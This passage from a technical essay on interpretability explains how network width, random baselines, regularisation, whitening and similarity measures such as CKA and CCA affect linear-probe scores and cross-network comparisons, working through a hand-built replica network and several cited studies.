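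So 768 random dimensions provided much of the benefit of training, but not all of it. Half of the random network's apparent deficit in the first comparison came from the researchers' probe settings. Within the DINOv3 family, R² rose from 0.855 for the smallest of three models to 0.914 for the largest. This is weak evidence about the effect of width, because larger models differ in other ways too.

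For some labels, training the network makes almost no difference to probe accuracy. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) used 32,054 molecules to probe a 256-dimensional network that designs molecules. The probes recovered properties such as molecular size very well, but an untrained network of the same architecture scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property. On an index of drug-likeness, the two scored 0.581 and 0.586. The molecule's structure is part of the input, and a random network evidently preserves enough of it for probes to recover these properties. They tried only one random initialization, but the differences are so small that another is unlikely to change the conclusion.

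A S and colleagues also fitted probes to shuffled labels. For a training set of about 25,600 molecules, the formula above predicts 54% accuracy on the training set itself. On held-out molecules, the probes performed at chance, scoring a random positive example above a random negative one between 49% and 52% of the time. Testing on held-out data therefore removes the accuracy gained by fitting noise, but the untrained network still scores high because the probe has found a real pattern in its activations.

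In one experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes of the language model BERT with probes of 100 randomly reinitialized copies. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive. Each was trained on 900 reviews and had 768 input dimensions. The formula gives 99% training accuracy on pure noise for those numbers, so the experiment scored the probes on held-out reviews. Probes of every layer of the pretrained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes of the random copies. With so few reviews, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from pretraining, and the later layers did show a trend in that direction.

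In another experiment in the same work, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the language model Pythia-160M's representations of their names. R² was about 0.45 in the embedding table, before any attention or MLP layer. With the embeddings kept and all later weights randomized, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The fully trained model did better than that, but anyone comparing it with random guessing would have credited its layers with much information that was already in the embeddings.

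More recent language models show a similar pattern under a different test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measures how well particular features can be detected in a model's activations, with a score of 0.5 meaning chance. Trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and randomly initialized versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68.

When two networks differ in width, an untrained copy of each is thus a better baseline than random guessing, because it has the same number of dimensions as the network it copies. Goldstein's three probes had no such baseline. For the original network, it would have shown how much of the 85.2% accuracy a probe can get from 128 random numbers per token. A hand-built replica has no obvious untrained version, which is one reason comparisons like his also need remedies such as control tasks and projections to a common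 width.

### How many dimensions are best for new data?

A wider embedding can lower a probe's score on held-out data. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *Optimal Representation Size*, using a simplified model of pretraining followed by probing. In the model, pretraining finds the m directions in which unlabeled data vary most, and a linear regression on those directions is then fit to n labeled examples. The inputs are normally distributed, and the target is a linear function of them plus noise. The paper derives exact formulas for the errors when m and n are large and the regression weights are not penalized.

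The training error is proportional to 1 − m/n, so it falls in a straight line as dimensions are added and reaches zero at m = n. This happens whether or not the added directions are relevant to the target. The error on new data includes a term that grows with m. When m is below n, this term equals the noise variance, including any part of the target that the m directions miss, multiplied by

γ / (1 − γ), with γ = m/n.

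The same ratio appeared under the square root in the accuracy on random labels. The better a probe can fit noise, the more that noise disturbs its predictions on other examples. With 200 examples, the factor is 1.78 for 128 dimensions and 0.18 for 30, so the effect of noise is ten times as large for the wider probe. With 12,769 examples, the factors are 0.010 and 0.002, so width hardly matters. The term becomes extremely large near m = n and shrinks again beyond that point.

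Extra directions can also help the probe when they carry information about the target. Njaradi and colleagues find that the best number of directions to keep, m, depends on the amounts of pretraining data and labeled data. With plenty of pretraining data and few labels, a small m is best. With many labels, the regression can keep nearly all the directions. It should also keep nearly all of them when both kinds of data are scarce, because the estimated directions are too unreliable to choose between.

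They checked the pattern on two Pythia language models, with widths of 512 and 1,024. For nine standard language tasks, they reduced the activations to their top m principal components, fitted linear probes and recorded which m gave the highest accuracy on validation examples. They repeated this after replacing 80% of the training labels with random ones. The table gives the best m for three of the tasks and the average for all nine. Each figure is averaged over training-set sizes and stages of pretraining.

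| Task | Width 512 | Width 512, noisy labels | Width 1,024 | Width 1,024, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 364 | 227 | 672 | 355 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 273 | 106 | 428 | 167 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 17 | 10 | 65 | 16 |
| Average of nine tasks | 185 | 99 | 321 | 147 |

The best number of dimensions varied far more between tasks than between the two models. On the grammar task, the best probe used 3% of the dimensions in the narrower model and 6% in the wider one. Tasks with noisier labels usually needed fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts, although the smallest task, with 634 training examples, was an exception. On the film reviews, the effect of sample size also matched the theory over most of the range. With 2,000 labeled examples, accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of dimensions, while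 with all 67,349 it kept improving up to the full width.

The correction for width therefore varies in size and can even change direction. With a few hundred inputs, a probe on a 128-dimensional network could score 25 points higher than a probe on a 30-dimensional one on the data used for fitting, but lower on new data, even if both networks represent the same information.

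## Does the geometry of the representation change the probe's score?

The two versions of Goldstein's replica have the same 30 dimensions, but their probe scores differ by 8.5 points. Goldstein changed only how y combines with the 26 numbers for x, which is a change of geometry. A linear change of this kind can have a large effect on the classifier a researcher obtains, even though it cannot affect the best linear classifier.

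### Changes that a probe can undo

Suppose that one network's activation for an input is h and another's is h′ = Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. The matrix may rotate the cloud of points, stretch it or mix its coordinates. For any probe of the first network, with weights w and constant b, there is a probe of the second with

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·c.

The second probe's score is w′·(Ah + c) + b − w′·c = w·h + b, the same as the first probe's score on every input. The argument also works in reverse, so the two networks allow the same linear classifiers and have the same best accuracy. Their smallest logistic loss is also the same, because the loss depends only on the scores. Lifting a corner of the sheet of paper was different because it added a coordinate, x times y, that is not a linear function of the old ones.

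Any such map A, like a rotation, can leave a network's outputs unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of A cancels the map.

Researchers often fit probes with an L2 penalty, which adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the loss to discourage large weights. Rotating the representation doesn't change the length of the w that the probe needs, and the constant b, which is usually not penalised, absorbs a shift. As Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) note in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, neither change affects the accuracy of a penalised probe. Stretching or shrinking individual coordinates does affect it. If a coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size, the probe needs ten times the weight to use it as before, and the penalty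 on that weight is a hundred times as large.

### A label in a small coordinate

Let the label y be +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. (This y is not the token in Casper's task.) The activations have two coordinates. The first equals y on 75% of the inputs with each label and −y on the rest. The second is always 0.1y, so it is small, but its sign always matches the label.

A ridge probe adds the L2 penalty to the average squared error of a least-squares fit. With λ = 0.1, setting the derivatives to zero gives

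1.1w₁ + 0.05w₂ = 0.5
0.05w₁ + 0.11w₂ = 0.1.

The solution is w₁ ≈ 0.42 and w₂ ≈ 0.72. The table shows this probe's scores for inputs with y = +1, along with two alternatives.

| Probe | Weights | Score if coordinate 1 is right | Score if coordinate 1 is wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.1 | (0.42, 0.72) | 0.49 | −0.35 | 75% |
| No penalty | (0, 10) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Penalty 0.1, coordinate 2 multiplied by ten | (0.05, 0.89) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 100% |

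All three probes had the same information available. The first did not use it because a weight of 10 on the second coordinate would have added a penalty of 0.1 × 10² = 10, while setting both weights to zero gives a total loss of only 1. Its accuracy jumps to 100% once the penalty coefficient falls below about 0.015.

Stopping the fit too early has a similar effect. Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In this example, with no penalty, weights starting at zero and a step size of 0.5, the accuracy stays at 75% for 53 steps and reaches 100% at the 54th. If the second coordinate is multiplied by ten, the accuracy reaches 100% after one step.

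### The first and second versions of the replica

Goldstein describes a first version that holds y and xᵢ, and a second that holds y but, for some i, replaces xᵢ with xᵢ − y. Adding y back recovers xᵢ, so the second version's activations are an invertible linear transformation of the first's. If both versions give the same answers, the best linear classifier must be equally accurate on both.

The second version's probe scored 84.0%. Converting its weights with the formula above would give a probe of the first version that also scores 84.0%, so the probe fitted to the first version, at 75.5%, scored at least 8.5 points below the best possible score. Goldstein adjusted the MLP to match, so the two versions should give the same answers, although he reports checking all the pairs only for the first. Differences in their answers could explain the whole gap only if the versions disagreed on more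 than a thousand pairs.

The mismatch between logistic loss and accuracy, which made a fitted probe fail on the XOR corners, can't explain the gap either. Without a penalty, a fit that reached the minimum would make the same mistakes on both versions. The remaining explanations are a penalty, a solver that stopped early, or a bug, which Goldstein warns is likely in work done over a weekend. He doesn't name the solver or the penalty, or say whether he rescaled the activations.

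An early stop seems more likely than a penalty, because the replica's coordinates are large and vary by very different amounts. The number y ranges from 0 to 112 and has a standard deviation of 33. If a neuron computes y minus a cut-off, the coordinate that holds the cut-off needs a high filler value, such as 200, in every row where the cut-off doesn't apply. If it held a cut-off of 60 in 20 rows and 200 in the other 93, its standard deviation would be 53, entirely because the cut-off applies in some rows and not others. Coordinates like these slow gradient descent, but they also make a penalty matter less, because even a small weight has a large effect on the score.

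The filler values also show how arbitrary a hand-built geometry can be. Replacing every 200 with 2,000 would keep the same neurons at zero and leave every answer unchanged, but it would spread the activations much farther apart. The change isn't linear, because it moves only some rows, so it could also alter the best linear classifier.

The best linear classifier for the replica therefore has an accuracy between 84.0% and roughly 93.7%, the limit derived earlier for a score that rises steadily with y. The best one for the original has an accuracy of at least 85.2%, and possibly higher, since the same fitting procedure may not have found the best classifier there either. The three scores therefore don't show which network is more linearly decodable. They also aren't evidence that the original combines x and y as the second version does, because an optimal probe would score the same on both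 versions.

### Standardising and whitening

Researchers can reduce the influence of scale by standardising the activations before they fit the probe, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, where they probed small models that answer questions about traffic scenes. They had noticed that the variances of individual dimensions differed substantially between layers, which could make some probes harder to fit than others. Standardising can't change whether a concept is linearly separable, because it is an invertible linear map with a shift.

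In the two-coordinate example, standardising makes the second coordinate equal to y, and the penalised probe reaches 100%. But this works only because the small direction lies along a coordinate axis. If we rotate the cloud by 45 degrees first, both new coordinates have similar variances, so standardising hardly changes the geometry, and a probe with the same penalty scores 75% again.

Whitening solves this problem by rescaling along the principal components instead, so that every direction has variance 1. If two clouds differ by an invertible linear map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection, because no other linear map keeps the variance at 1 in every direction. A converged probe with any L2 penalty would therefore score the same on both versions of the replica after whitening. Standardising wouldn't guarantee this, because subtracting y from some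 coordinates changes their correlations, and standardising doesn't undo that change.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, write the ordinary penalty in whitened coordinates as

λ(v₁²/σ₁² + v₂²/σ₂² + …),

where vⱼ is the probe's weight on whitened direction j and σⱼ² is that direction's variance before whitening. Directions with little variance receive the heaviest penalty. In one of their simulations, a small feature indicated the label reliably, and a feature five times as large agreed with it on 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. A logistic fit to 1,000 examples relied too heavily on the large feature and used random noise coordinates to fit the exceptions. After whitening, test accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples.

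Whitening can also amplify noise. If a direction contains only negligible noise, dividing by its standard deviation gives that noise the same variance as every other direction. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances before they divide. In the replica, the three position dimensions are constant at the third token, so a researcher would have to drop them before standardising or whitening.

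### Is a large direction an important one?

The scale of activations can differ greatly between trained transformers. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activation in each of 24 model checkpoints from eight families, all run on the same 5,000 texts. It was in the hundreds for the Qwen3.5 models and about 700,000 for Gemma3-27B-it. In 22 of the 24 checkpoints, the largest value occurred in the residual stream, where researchers usually place probes. If all of one network's activations were a thousand times as large as another's, the same penalty setting would be a million times weaker for the first network.

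Very large activations can also dominate the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large values in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance there. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of components to reach the same share.

A penalty that favours large directions would be useful if those were the directions the network used. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, find some support for this. They probed the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama-2-7B for the birth years of people named in 8,000 prompts. In principal-component coordinates, a ridge probe's weight on a direction is

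covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n),

where λ here multiplies a penalty added to the total squared error over n examples. Without the penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get a large weight from a tiny chance covariance.

One experiment tested whether the model used a probe's direction by copying one person's value along it into another person's activations. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the first person's. With the unpenalised probe's direction, the average squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalised probe's direction, it fell to 7.1.

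The unpenalised probe nevertheless fitted its training data better, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251. Testing on held-out data revealed the problem in Llama-2-7B, but not in a second network, a small transformer of width 64. In that transformer, the unpenalised probe was more accurate even on held-out data, although changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output.

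Large variance alone was a poor indicator of which directions Llama-2-7B used. Its top principal component had a variance of 25,570, compared with only 3.83 along the best penalised probe's direction. Emneby and colleagues also chose the penalty by its effect on interventions, which a researcher who measured only probe accuracy could not do.

Holstege and colleagues want to remove the preference for large directions, while Emneby and colleagues want to keep some of it. They disagree partly because their goals differ. A score meant to measure what is linearly decodable shouldn't change when someone rescales the activations. But scale can be a clue to what a trained network uses, because training can influence where information ends up.

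Kutluozen and colleagues give an example in which the geometry changes but the probe's score does not. In their experiment with pairs of numbers, they trained the network with and without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. At a width of 1,024, a linear probe could read the pair perfectly from either version, but the pair accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations with weight decay and only 78% without it.

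Nothing similar shaped the replica, because Goldstein chose its scales himself. Its "wall" neurons have an output weight of 1,000, so a difference of half a unit in a coordinate that ranges up to 200 can decide the answer. A penalty tuned to find the directions that matter in a trained network may therefore be wrong for the replica, where a small variation can be essential.

### Comparing the directions of probes

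Researchers also compare the probes themselves, for example to see whether two probes respond to the same feature. They usually use cosine similarity, w·v / (|w||v|), which is 1 when the two weight vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Changing the geometry of the representation can change this value even when each probe still classifies every input as before.

In the two-coordinate example, the penalised weights (0.42, 0.72) and the unpenalised weights (0, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.86. If we multiply the second coordinate by ten and divide both probes' weights on it by ten, each probe gives the same scores as before, but their cosine similarity drops to 0.17.

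Mahalanobis cosine similarity avoids this by including the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv)).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The measure is therefore the correlation between the scores. In the example, it is 0.61 both before and after the rescaling.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used Mahalanobis similarity to compare probes that detect false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe on one kind of truth or lie, tested it on another, and measured its similarity to a probe trained on the second kind. They scored performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Mahalanobis similarity predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with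 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimension below 100, so thousands of directions along which they hardly varied could distort the ordinary cosine.

In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) extended the result to three language models, several layers and 24 datasets. R² was between 0.935 and 0.994 in every setting, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for ordinary cosine similarity. They also explain why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the difference between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class. If the classes are balanced and the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(s/√2). When the best probe separates the classes very well, the similarity to that probe is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten as s grows,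 and the flattening largely cancels when AUROC is plotted against similarity.

| s | Similarity | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + similarity/√π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.005 |

A high R² is less surprising because the measure can be seen as a correlation, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe should also perform well. The method can't predict performance on a new task without labels, because it needs labelled data from that task to train the reference probe. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested only two-class problems in the residual streams of language models. R² fell to 0.79 when they used reference probes that point from one class's average to the other's. In simulations, it fell to 0.84 with unbalanced classes and 0.67 when the classes were hard to separate.

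*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions with high variance and means far from zero dominate the cosine similarity between word representations, and suggested standardising each dimension. For probe directions, this means using the variances in Σ and ignoring the correlations. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that the standardised version had an R² of 0.44 in the original truthfulness setting, where it did no better than ordinary cosine similarity, and 0.002 on standard language tasks.

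All of these comparisons are between probes of the same network. A probe of Goldstein's original network has 128 weights and a probe of his replica has 30, so they have no common space in which to measure the angle between them. Adding 98 zeros to the shorter list would let us calculate an angle, but it would be arbitrary, because reordering the dimensions of either network would change the angle without affecting what the network does.

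The probes' scores can still be compared, because each probe gives one score per input whatever the network's width. Harvey and colleagues fit a linear decoder for the same target to each of two networks, run both on the same inputs, and take the inner product of the two lists of scores. If each list's mean is subtracted first, dividing the inner product by the lists' norms gives a correlation, as Mahalanobis similarity does within one network. Computing this correlation for the original and the second version of the replica would show whether the two probes respond similarly to the same pairs, which can't be determined from their accuracies of 85.2% and 84.0%.

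## Can CKA and similar measures compare networks of different widths?

CKA and similar measures can compare networks of any two widths because they compare whole sets of activations input by input, as we can also do with the scores of two probes. If a 128-dimensional network and a 30-dimensional one process the same inputs, we can check whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other, without matching up any coordinates. However, a high score doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will do equally well on both networks, and most of these measures give higher scores to wider networks unless researchers correct for width.

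### Five measures

Let X be a matrix of one network's activations, with a row for each of n inputs, a column for each dimension, and each column's mean subtracted. Let Y be the same for the other network, using the same inputs. X and Y may have different numbers of columns, but XXᵀ and YYᵀ are both n-by-n, because each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its usual linear form, treats the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. The same number can be calculated from the columns:

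CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 if no column of X is correlated with any column of Y. It is 1 if a rotation or reflection and a change of overall scale turn one cloud of points into the other.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower network runs out of dimensions. If p is the smaller width and ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the correlations, a common summary is

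CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p.

An invertible linear map doesn't change which weighted sums are available, so it doesn't change this score.

Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two clouds of points after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. If the widths differ, Harvey and colleagues add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. Adding zeros made the angle between two probes arbitrary, but it is harmless here because the calculation minimizes the distance over all rotations and reflections.

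Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs in each network and then correlates the two networks' rankings of those pairs. Mutual nearest neighbours, a simpler measure, finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and reports the fraction that the two networks share.

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same |
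|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map |
| CKA | Rotation, overall scale |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation (and overall scale, if both clouds are first given the same size) |
| RSA with straight-line distances | Anything that preserves the order of the distances |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that preserves each input's k nearest neighbours |

CCA, like the best linear classifier, is unaffected by any invertible linear map, so of the five measures it comes closest to treating two representations as a converged, unpenalised probe would. For example, CCA between the two versions of Goldstein's replica is 1, but CKA is below 1 because the linear map between the versions is not a rotation.

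### A CKA near 1 with a 50-point probe gap

Suppose one network has a width of 1, and its activations for four inputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A second network has a width of 2. Its first coordinate is the same as the first network's, and its second coordinate is 1, −1, 1 and −1. Then YᵀX has the entries 4 and 0, XᵀX is 4, and YᵀY has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. CKA is therefore

16 / (4 × √32) ≈ 0.71.

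Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 changes the diagonal of YᵀY to 4 and 0.04 and raises CKA to 16 / (4 × 4.0002) ≈ 0.99995.

Suppose a label is 1 where the second coordinate is positive and 0 where it is negative. A probe of the wider network can predict this label perfectly by putting all its weight on the second coordinate, whether or not we have shrunk that coordinate. In the narrower network, inputs 1 and 2 have the same activation but different labels, and so do inputs 3 and 4, so any probe gets one of each pair wrong and has an accuracy of 50%.

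| | Second coordinate at full size | Multiplied by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.71 | 0.99995 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| RSA, straight-line distances | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbour shared (k = 1) | 0.50 | 1 |
| Best probe accuracy, narrow network | 50% | 50% |
| Best probe accuracy, wide network | 100% | 100% |

Procrustes similarity here is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to ‖Y‖, the size of the wider cloud. The 0.50 for nearest neighbours is an average, because at full size each input has two equally close neighbours.

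None of these scores shows the 50-point gap. CCA does not show it in either column because it divides by the smaller width. A CCA of 1 means only that everything a linear read-out can recover from the narrower network can also be recovered from the wider one. The original could therefore contain much that the replica lacks, even if their CCA were 1.

CKA is less sensitive to small coordinates than Procrustes distance is. If we multiply the second coordinate by ε, the Procrustes distance is 2ε but CKA is 1/√(1 + ε⁴), which differs from 1 by about ε⁴/2. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out the same fourth power and suggest that it makes CKA insensitive to moderate differences.

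### Why researchers adopted CKA

Linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since 1976. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it in 2019 to compare neural networks, partly because of a flaw in CCA. If a network has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, a linear read-out can usually produce any list of scores, one per input. All such networks allow the same read-outs, so any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as CCA, must give them all the same score.

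This would be a problem in Goldstein's case. He had 12,769 inputs, but x takes only 113 values and the original network has 128 dimensions. With fixed attention, the original's representation of x could therefore have a CCA of 1 with any replica's, however bad the replica is.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that similarity measures should take scale into account, because training depends on it and because networks trained from different random starting weights tend to agree on their high-variance directions. CKA can be seen as a version of CCA that weights each direction by its variance.

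The measures were tested on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for CCA and its variants. CKA's advantage was much less clear in transformers, where every measure did reasonably well and one form of CCA was among the best.

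In a comparison of networks of different widths, CKA between separately trained networks rose towards 1 as the layers became wider, and networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest one. The rise may be partly an artefact, since unrelated activations also get higher CKA scores when they have more dimensions.

In one experiment, CKA and linear probes agreed well about a network that had become less accurate when its layers were repeated to make it eight times as deep. CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through.

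### An average over many labels

CKA and CCA are related to probes through the inner product of two read-outs' scores, which Harvey and colleagues use to compare networks on one label. If a label assigns a random number to each input, CKA is the average of this inner product over all such labels, divided by a normalising factor that keeps it between 0 and 1.

In CKA, the read-out weight on each dimension is proportional to that dimension's covariance with the label, because the penalty applies only to the size of the weights. For a label z, the scores are proportional to XXᵀz, so high-variance directions have a large influence. CCA instead corresponds to ordinary least squares, which corrects for the variance, and ridge regression lies between the two.

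In the example with four inputs, every label with a mean of zero is a mixture of three patterns. The table shows how strongly CKA's read-out responds to each pattern when the second coordinate is multiplied by 0.1.

| Label pattern | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

CKA is the cosine between the two columns of numbers, so the label that the narrow network lacks hardly affects it. The third pattern is the XOR of the other two, and no linear read-out can recover it from either network. For CCA, the non-zero responses would all be 1, which would make the cosine 0.71. Dividing the dot product by the smaller width, instead of by the product of the columns' lengths, gives the 1 in the earlier table.

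CKA therefore measures something broader than a probe does. It averages over all n − 1 independent label patterns for n inputs, or 12,768 patterns for Casper's task, while Goldstein's probes tested only one. Most of these patterns would interest nobody, and two networks can agree on nearly all of them while differing on the one that matters.

The average can also be low when two networks agree on the label of interest. Much of the variance in Goldstein's replica comes from the arbitrary filler values, so its CKA with the original would depend heavily on whether the original has similar high-variance patterns.

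Harvey and colleagues analyse regression and leave the extension to classifiers for future work. They also show that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations implies a small average difference between read-outs. The reverse can fail if the differences are spread over many directions.

### Why width raises the scores

Random activations from two unrelated networks don't have a CKA of zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why. Suppose the networks have widths dₓ and d_y, and all dimensions are independent with variance 1. Each dimension of one network has a small chance covariance with each dimension of the other. These covariances average zero, but their squares average 1/(n − 1), and the numerator of CKA adds up the squares. The expected total is

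dₓ · d_y / (n − 1).

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the resulting score, which simplifies to

CKA ≈ √( dₓ/(dₓ + n + 1) · d_y/(d_y + n + 1) ).

The table uses this formula for unrelated, normally distributed activations with n = 200. The expected CCA is then the larger width divided by n − 1. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected value for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

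| Widths | CKA | CCA | Nearest neighbours (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 30 and 128 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 128 and 128 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

A useless replica 128 dimensions wide would have a higher CKA with the original network than a useless replica 30 dimensions wide. Similar networks also get inflated scores. Gröger and colleagues show that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA can approach 1 as the widths grow, even when the true CKA is below 1.

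Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the nominal width can be misleading here too. A null baseline for real data comes from shuffling the rows of Y, which pairs each input's activations in one network with a random input's activations in the other. The average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(PRₓ · PR_y) / (n − 1),

where PRₓ and PR_y are the participation ratios of the two sets of activations. This is because averaging YYᵀ over shuffles keeps its total variance but removes all information about which inputs are similar. Dividing by the norms in CKA then turns the total variances into participation ratios.

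Before we shrink the second coordinate in the four-input example, the participation ratios are 1 and 2, so the baseline is √2/3 ≈ 0.47. Two thirds of the shuffles give a CKA of 0.71 and the other third give 0. The observed 0.71 is therefore no evidence of similarity. The two networks do share a coordinate, but four inputs are too few to show it.

### Correcting for width

One remedy is debiased CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues adopted in a later version of their work. It leaves out the diagonals of the two tables, where each input is multiplied by itself. Those entries are large and positive in any network, so they look like agreement between the networks. Debiased CKA also makes a small correction to the remaining entries, and its value can be slightly negative.

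Murphy and colleagues showed how much this matters by comparing image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA fell only slightly for brain scans (fMRI) and not at all for magnetic recordings (MEG). Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data, and with the correct order it was slightly positive for fMRI and still zero for MEG. Researchers can record every dimension of an artificial network, but brain recordings cover only a sample of neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) offers an estimator that also corrects for this.

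Gröger and colleagues propose a more general correction that works for any of the five measures:

1. Calculate the score for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and calculate the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Subtract the threshold from the real score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. If the result is negative, report zero.

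With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1. In simulations, the corrected scores of unrelated data stayed at zero for every width tested. The corrected CKA scores closely matched those from debiased CKA.

The shuffles must respect any structure in the inputs. If we shuffled all of Casper's 12,769 pairs freely, the baseline for networks of widths 30 and 128 would be below 0.005, and almost any similarity would look impressive. But the part of the activations that depends on x has only 113 independent items. If the replica stored 26 random numbers for each x and the original stored 128, the formula would give a baseline of 0.31. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data, which here could mean exchanging whole rows of the image.

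### Searching over layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This favors deeper networks, because they have more layers to compare and the highest of many scores tends to be larger by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper bound on this effect that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They correct for the effect by applying the same shuffle to all layers and recording the highest score, then repeating this with new shuffles and setting the threshold from the recorded maxima. Correcting each comparison separately and then choosing the highest score still leaves an upward bias.

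The two biases affected a prominent claim about large models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations of different networks converge as the networks grow, even if one processes images and the other text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of vision and language models. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so large biases were likely. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's capability.

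| Measure | Correlation before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

They conclude that the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappears. That may be too strong for linear CKA, since a correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend, but debiased CKA supports it. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, and its correlation was still 0.65 until they also corrected for the search over layers, so the search probably accounts for much of the original trend. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, but the increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared.

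The trend in nearest neighbours survived. As models get larger, they become more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in how close. Two models can still have the same nearest neighbours and differ in probe accuracy. If one corner of the earlier sheet of paper is lifted by half the sheet's side length, each corner keeps the same two nearest neighbours, so the score for k = 2 is 1. But the best linear classifier's accuracy on XOR rises from 75% to 100%.

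### Do the scores track probe accuracy?

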